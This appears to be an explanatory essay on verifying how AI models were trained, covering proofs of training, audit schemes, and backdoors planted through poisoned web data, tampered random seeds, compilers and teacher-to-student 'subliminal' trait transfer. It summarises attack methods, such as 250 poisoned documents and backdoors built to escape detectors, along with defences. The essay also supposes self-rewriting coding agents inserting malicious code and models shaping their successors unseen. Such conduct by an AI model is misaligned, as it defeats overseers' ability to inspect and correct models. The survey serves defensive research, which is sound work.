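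Arun and colleagues estimate that producing a proof takes at least ten thousand times as much work as the calculation itself. They cite a 2024 system that needed about 15 minutes for a single training step. Fine-tuning, in which the trainer adjusts a finished model, can take less work to prove if only a small set of added weights changes. Even so, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that VeriLoRA, a system for proving this kind of fine-tuning, needs about 250 seconds per step for a 13-billion-weight model.

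Rounding is a problem here too. The usual proof systems work with whole numbers, for which the order of addition doesn't matter, so they prove an approximation of what the GPU computed. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), for instance, guarantees only that the training followed the rules within set tolerances. The published weights match the proof exactly only if the trainer used the proof system's simplified arithmetic.

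*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes a kind of proof that takes less computation but shows only that the finished weights reach a claimed score on inputs that an auditor chooses. The amount of computation doesn't depend on the number of training steps, but the proof doesn't show how the trainer obtained the weights. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) adds that proofs of training generally hide the data but reveal the training procedure, which is often a trade secret too.

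### Who could check a frontier model?

Only another large AI company or a government could afford to repeat the full training of a model like Llama 3.1 405B, and a developer is unlikely to give a competitor its training data. The developer could repeat parts of the run on a separate cluster, as SolarWinds now does with its builds, but the public would still have to trust the developer.

An auditor under a confidentiality agreement could replay random segments of the training at modest cost. But the company may not accept moving its data and checkpoints to the auditor's hardware. If the auditor uses the company's cluster, an intruder there could interfere with the replay, much as SUNSPOT would have interfered with a second build on the same server.

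Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a way to check a large run without giving outsiders the data or the model's design:

1. Before training, the company publishes hashes of the data, the starting weights and a secret description of the model.
2. During training, it records hashes of intermediate results at every step.
3. Devices that the auditor controls record hashes of the traffic between the company's machines, which makes it harder to invent records of a run that never took place.
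4. The auditor picks steps at random. The company repeats them and produces zero-knowledge proofs for a sample of the results.

They estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model like Llama 3.1 405B, or $2 million to $10 million on a budget of $100 million. Storing the weights for 100 consecutive steps would take 81 terabytes, which is modest for a cluster that trains such a model. The proofs would cover the arithmetic the GPU actually performs, so the method needs exact determinism but doesn't have to allow for rounding differences.

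Nobody has built the proposed system. The paper estimates that a working prototype would take about 36 months, and it lists thirteen unsolved problems. The most serious is proving the gradient calculation, which, according to the paper, nobody has done for even a million weights. This claim is hard to reconcile with the training proofs described elsewhere in the paper, unless it refers to proofs of the GPU's real arithmetic. The cost estimate leaves out the method of splitting models that makes determinism so expensive. The design also does not yet cover reinforcement learning or "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only part of their weights for each token, although both are increasingly important in the most capable systems.

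The sampling would catch large deviations more reliably than small ones. If at least 1% of the entries in a table of results are wrong, checking 4,605 random entries is practically certain to find one. If only one entry in a million is wrong, the same check has less than a 1% chance of finding it.

### What fully open models publish

Donaghy and colleagues name a few smaller models (OLMo, Apertus, Marin and Pythia) whose developers publish the data and the training recipe along with the weights. Anyone with enough computing power could follow the recipe and get a similar model. But they argue that even a faithful repetition would produce slightly different weights, so its hash would not match the published file's. A successful repetition would support the claim that the recipe works, but it would not show whether somebody had altered the released weights. Donaghy and colleagues mention no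 outsider who has rebuilt any of these models.

Open-1B is meant to close this gap. Its developers released the full dataset, the training code, the checkpoints and a checking program that runs on ordinary processors as well as NVIDIA and Apple GPUs. They compared hashes after restarts themselves, but they report no completed check by anyone outside the company, though they describe how volunteers could divide up the steps.

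Even a complete replay would start with data someone else had selected. About 80% of Open-1B's training text comes from two public collections of web pages, DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu. Their makers used trained classifiers to decide which pages were good enough to keep. These classifiers resemble a distribution's bootstrap seed because they are earlier models that shaped the new model's training data. Replaying the run can confirm that Open-1B learned from these pages, but checking how they were chosen would require repeating the selection too.

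## Backdoors that a faithfully repeated training run reproduces

If volunteers replayed all 80,957 steps of Open-1B's training and every hash matched, this would show that nobody had swapped or edited the finished weights. *AI Integrity* (2026) recommends checksums and signed checkpoints against that kind of tampering. But the replay uses the same data and random numbers as the original run, so if either put a backdoor into the original weights, the replayed weights would contain it too.

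### A few hundred documents among billions of words

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger, such as an unusual phrase. An attacker may be able to plant one without access to the developer's computers, because much of the training text comes from public websites. Researchers call this data poisoning.

Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%, which is an impractical amount for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, each with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. These documents were meant to plant a harmless backdoor that makes the model write gibberish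 after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It did not work with 100 documents. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, or roughly one in every 620,000 of the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model.

The figure of 250 may not hold for backdoors more sophisticated than producing gibberish, or for models larger than 13 billion weights, which is small by current standards. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a second backdoor, which switched the model's language from English to German. But when they fine-tuned an existing model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data.

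Later work suggests that different kinds of damage follow different rules. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) finds that the damage to a model's prediction of ordinary text grows roughly as a power of the poisoned *share* of its training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines poisoning through public discussion pages, with the aim of making a model favour one of two named entities without a trigger. A clean model with 65 million weights favoured the chosen entity 55.3% of the time. Poisoning 0.1% of the tokens raised this to 73.9%, and poisoning 0.001% raised it to 58.3%. Instruction training, which turns a raw model into an assistant, then removed much of the shift. The smallest model kept about 40% of it, and models with 709 million and 1.3 billion weights kept less than 15%.

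One person reading 250 words a minute without breaks would need about 7,600 years to search a trillion words for such documents. A program can search much faster, but somebody has to specify what to look for.

Besides being longer, training data is harder to review than source code because a document has no defined effect by itself. It changes a huge number of weights very slightly, and the result depends on all the other documents. A reviewer who came across Thompson's codenih function could work out what it does, because each line of a program has a defined effect. If the same reviewer found one of the 250 documents, they might think it odd without being able to say whether it was dangerous. Liu and Sharma's system looks for undeclared training data, so it would not help either if the developer had collected the poisoned pages in good faith and declared them.

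Many developers fine-tune a downloaded model rather than train one from scratch. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) lists as one threat a downloaded model with a backdoor that later training on clean data fails to remove. Someone who checks only the fine-tuning starts from the same download, just as everyone who rebuilt NixOS started from the same seed.

### Looking for the backdoor in the weights

A checker who can't read the data can't always find a backdoor by inspecting the finished model instead, as Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that decides on loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it alter a few insignificant digits of any application so that the model approves it.

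Formally, honest training produces a classifier *h*. The dishonest trainer produces another classifier *h′* together with a key. Given any input *x*, the holder of the key can compute a very similar input *x′* that *h′* classifies the opposite way. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish *h′* from *h*. There are two main results:

- **An auditor who can only query the model.** A trainer can plant an undetectable backdoor in *any* model, provided that secure digital signatures exist. The backdoored model reacts only to inputs that contain a valid signature. Without the private key, nobody can find even one input on which it differs from the clean model.
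- **An auditor who sees all the weights and the training data.** A trainer can still do it for two simple kinds of network, each with a single hidden layer. The proofs assume that certain problems are hard to solve: for one kind, a problem related to the lattices used in modern cryptography, and for the other, finding a faint pattern in random data.

In the second result, the trainer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers, choosing ones that look random but aren't. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the backdoor stays undetectable even if the trainer reveals those numbers. A checker who replayed the training with the same numbers would get identical weights, including the backdoor.

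They propose that the customer supply the random numbers, that the trainer prove it drew them properly, or that several parties generate them together. Open-1B's method should also make this attack much harder, because the trainer can choose only the random seed. Publishing a hash of the starting weights would not be enough, because it fixes them without showing where they came from.

The second result is narrow, however. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that in one of the two constructions, someone without the key can fool the model even more effectively than the key's owner. They extend the theory to networks with many layers, provided that the first layer is fixed, random and compresses the input, the remaining layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs are whole numbers from a limited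 range. Their backdoor makes very different inputs produce almost the same output. Again, only the random numbers for the first layer differ from honest training, and here even unlimited computing power would barely help an auditor detect the difference.

Another extension covers language models, but it relies on a method of scrambling programs that *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) calls impractical. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes more practical constructions, which researchers have tested against selected defences but have no proof that they are undetectable. The theorems therefore rule out an inspection method that works on every model, but they don't show that the backdoors attackers are likely to plant are impossible to find.

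*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a defender can reconstruct the trigger rule of some backdoors planted through poisoned data. The theorem covers backdoors that enter training only through the labels that distinguish triggers from ordinary inputs. If training on the poisoned examples teaches the model to recognise triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it this way either. Consistent with this, experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights found that the attack and the reconstruction both succeeded when the secret rule was simple, and both did no better than chance when it was cryptographically hard. Kaneko notes that the theorem concerns reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists.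 Because the defender also needs examples of the trigger first, the result helps most after an incident.

Researchers have built scanners to find unknown triggers. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents research behind one for models with public weights. The scanner relies on the fact that models tend to memorise poisoned examples. It makes the model generate text, looks for recurring fragments, and tests whether they behave like triggers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as about one in five. The largest model tested had 14 billion weights.

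The scanner is meant mainly for fixed triggers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's first step on a backdoor whose trigger is an obsessive way of writing about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor.

The programmers at Bell Labs noticed that Thompson's compiler had grown and contained an extra function, but a poisoned model has the same number of weights as a clean one. Examining a model's internal workings has given mixed results. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studied models with 1 to 24 billion weights that switch language after a trigger, and found that the backdoor largely uses the components that handle ordinary French and German. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found internal signals in similar models that reliably indicate a trigger. Switching off many of these signals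 rarely stopped the language change, though switching off certain others did. An auditor may therefore be able to recognise a trigger as it arrives without knowing how to remove the backdoor.

### Compiling a finished model

Even if the weights are clean, the software that prepares them for use can change how the model behaves. A deep-learning compiler rearranges a model's calculations to run faster on a particular chip. Light Blue Touchpaper's *ML models must also think about trusting trust* describes an early attack, ImpNet, in which a tampered compiler detects whether a model handles images or text and inserts a suitable backdoor. This resembles the part of Thompson's attack that targeted login. Because the compiler is an ordinary program, rebuilding it or applying DDC to it could expose the tampering.

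*Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) showed that compiling a model with a genuine compiler can activate a backdoor in it. A compiler may, for example, shorten (0.1*x* + 0.3 − 0.1) / √1 to 0.1*x* + 0.2, which is the same in ordinary arithmetic but can round differently on a computer. In a preliminary test with three widely used compilers, these differences were tiny and never changed the model's decision on 100 random inputs. The researchers then designed models that magnify the differences, and tested six models with the three compilers on two types of hardware. Before compilation, the backdoor's trigger had no effect and four backdoor detectors found nothing. After compilation, the trigger worked every time, while decisions on ordinary inputs stayed the same.

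The researchers also examined 100 of the most downloaded models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face and found "natural triggers" in 31. These are inputs for which the model's two highest-scoring answers are so close that compiling the model changes which one comes first. Nobody had planted anything in these models, so "backdoor" is a loose term for such inputs. But they show that testing a model before it is compiled can't establish how it will behave afterward.

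Wang, Li and colleagues extended the attack to language models in *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?* (2026). They tested four open Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 3 billion weights, on four tasks, including medical questions and robot control. When the models were compiled with PyTorch's Inductor compiler, the trigger produced the attacker's answer about 90% of the time on average. Without compilation, the models still answered correctly about 93% of the time when the trigger was present.

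The results for CUDAGraphs, a second way of speeding up the models, are less clear. The text gives an average success rate of 74%, but the 16 values in the table average about 61%. In the same table, the trigger also spoiled about 42% of the answers *without* compilation, so ordinary testing with the trigger would have revealed a problem. The trigger consists of optimised numbers that the attacker inserts after the model has converted its input text into numbers, so someone who can only type into a chat window could not use it directly. A second version of the attack needs no trigger but works only for inputs chosen in advance.

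Wang and colleagues recommend comparing the compiled model's answers with those of the uncompiled one, and report that a little extra training on clean examples is an effective defence. Software that produces identical bits with and without compilation should also prevent these attacks, since there would be no difference to magnify. A matching hash of the weights therefore verifies only part of what a user runs. The compiler, its settings and the number format are also part of the build environment, and safety tests should use the model in its final form.

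### Traits that pass from one model to another

In all these cases, the attacker tampers with something that goes into a model or with the software that runs it. Thompson's compiler also passed its backdoor on to the next compiler. Models can influence their successors too, since developers often train a "student" model on text that a "teacher" model has written.

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They gave a teacher model a strong preference for an animal, such as the owl, and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers from its output and trained a student model on the lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the teacher's far more often than it had before the training. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that the effect can also transfer capabilities and backdoors.

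Cloud and colleagues' explanation requires the two models to start from the same weights. Let *d* be the small change that turned the starting model into the teacher. On a given input, the teacher's output differs from the starting model's by about *Jd*, where the matrix *J* describes how the output responds to changes in the weights. From the same starting weights, a training step that reduces the squared difference between the student's output and the teacher's moves the student's weights in the direction *JᵀJd*. The component of this movement along *d* is proportional to *dᵀJᵀJd* = |*Jd*|², which is never negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher or sideways, but not away, even if the input has nothing to do with owls. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that this argument covers only a single step from the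 shared weights, while real training takes many.

The shared start helped a great deal but was not strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained many students on number lists and counted those that showed a stronger preference for the animal than every student in a control group. Among small Pythia models, 97% did so when teacher and student came from the same model, and the probability of naming the animal typically rose by 35 percentage points. When the models had different starting weights and saw their data in a different order, 19% did so, with a typical increase of 0.8 points. The gap was smaller for another family of models. The gap largely disappeared when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of from finished lists.

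Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training only a small set of added weights. In their experiments, the effect vanished when they trained all the weights, and it usually vanished when they tested the student with different instructions from those used in training. Tang and colleagues did get the effect while training all the weights of a small model, so it cannot be purely a product of LoRA. But Nief and colleagues' results are still evidence that the effect is fragile in the Qwen models they tested.

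In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) adapted this idea to ordinary text and made it more robust. They report that the attack worked whichever model wrote the data and whichever model learned from it. It survived 11 data-cleaning defences, including one in which another model paraphrased every example, and it could plant behaviours triggered by a password.

### How close is this to Thompson's attack?

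For a trusting-trust attack, the trait would have to persist from one model to the next. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this over ten generations in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*. They trained a copy of a Qwen model to name the owl, used its number lists to train a fresh copy of the original model, used that copy's lists to train another, and so on. On average over three chains, the first model named the owl in every answer, the next generation in 55.6% of answers and the tenth in 21.1%. The untreated model never named it in 300 attempts. The researchers picked two of the three chains because their first models produced many usable lists, so the trait might persist less well in a typical chain.

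Without the usual system prompt, the tenth generation stopped naming the owl altogether, but measurements inside the models still showed a shift toward the first model. A behavioural test under the wrong conditions could therefore miss a trait that is still there.

| Role | Thompson's compiler | Subliminal learning |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier | the tampered compiler binary | the teacher model |
| Material that looks clean | the compiler's source code | lists of numbers |
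| Successor | the next compiler binary | the student model |
| How it copies itself | code that recognises the compiler's source and adds itself again | a side effect of imitating the teacher |
| Accuracy of the copy | exact in every generation | falls from 100% to 56% to 21% |
| What can stop it | a change to the lines it looks for | often a student from a different starting model |

Subliminal learning only partly resembles Thompson's attack. In both cases, the successor inherits something that people who inspect the material would not see. But Thompson's source code was clean, and a different compiler would have turned it into a clean binary. The number lists, which the teacher wrote, carry the trait in their statistics, so anyone who trains a suitable student on them reproduces it. Subliminal learning is thus closer to data poisoning by a model than to a compiler that tampers with clean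 source. Thompson's backdoor also had a target and a purpose, whereas the owl preference spreads even though nothing in the teacher works to preserve it.

Models that write code are more like the compiler in the trusting-trust attack. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) studies coding agents that test themselves on benchmark tasks and then rewrite their own code to do better. An attacker who poisoned the benchmarks could get an agent to add malicious code to itself. The attack didn't work with every model or benchmark, and for one system the researchers had to change the agent's internal prompt, so they describe it as possible but not guaranteed.

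A model that writes the training code for its successor could in principle go further and insert instructions that shape the next model. Unlike Thompson's backdoor, this one would have to appear somewhere in the code or the data. People could find it there if they still read what the model writes and don't leave the review to another copy of the same model.

### Why DDC has no direct equivalent

DDC ends in an exact comparison because a compiler's source code determines what the compiler must output, whereas training data does not determine a model's weights. *An anomaly detection approach for backdoored neural networks* (2022) notes that random choices, such as the order of the examples, lead to different final weights. Two networks with different weights can even compute exactly the same function. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, does not change the output, so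 a layer of ten interchangeable units has 3,628,800 equivalent arrangements.

A checker can get an exact match only by fixing all the random choices, and then the second run is no longer independent of them. How much this matters depends on what the checker suspects:

- If it is the training *software*, repeating the run with an independently written library that gives the same bits would be a fair equivalent of DDC.
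- If it is the *teacher*, using another one changes the training data, so the weights will differ even if both teachers are harmless.
- If it is the *data*, every run on the same data can reproduce the backdoor, however independent the hardware and software are.

Researchers have proposed looser comparisons. *An anomaly detection approach for backdoored neural networks* proposes a method that trains many clean networks, measures how their weights normally vary, and flags a suspect network whose weights fall outside that range. The method detected all the backdoored face-recognition networks in its tests. But it needs a clean dataset and many complete training runs, which nobody could afford for a large language model. It would also miss Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoors in the networks covered by their second theorem, because those weights are designed to be indistinguishable from honestly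 trained ones.

*Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) proposes repeating training that a customer has paid someone else to do. A checker could then compare the two models' behavior rather than their weights. This could help against a dishonest trainer, but two honestly trained models also give different outputs for some inputs, and a comparison on ordinary inputs will almost never include the trigger. If both trainers receive the same poisoned data, the two models may give the same output even when the trigger is present.

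Another option is to use several unrelated teachers. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that this would often weaken an accidental trait, though *Phantom Transfer* shows that a deliberate one can pass between unrelated models. Vo and colleagues leave open whether a trait fades, survives or grows stronger when a student learns from several teachers at once.
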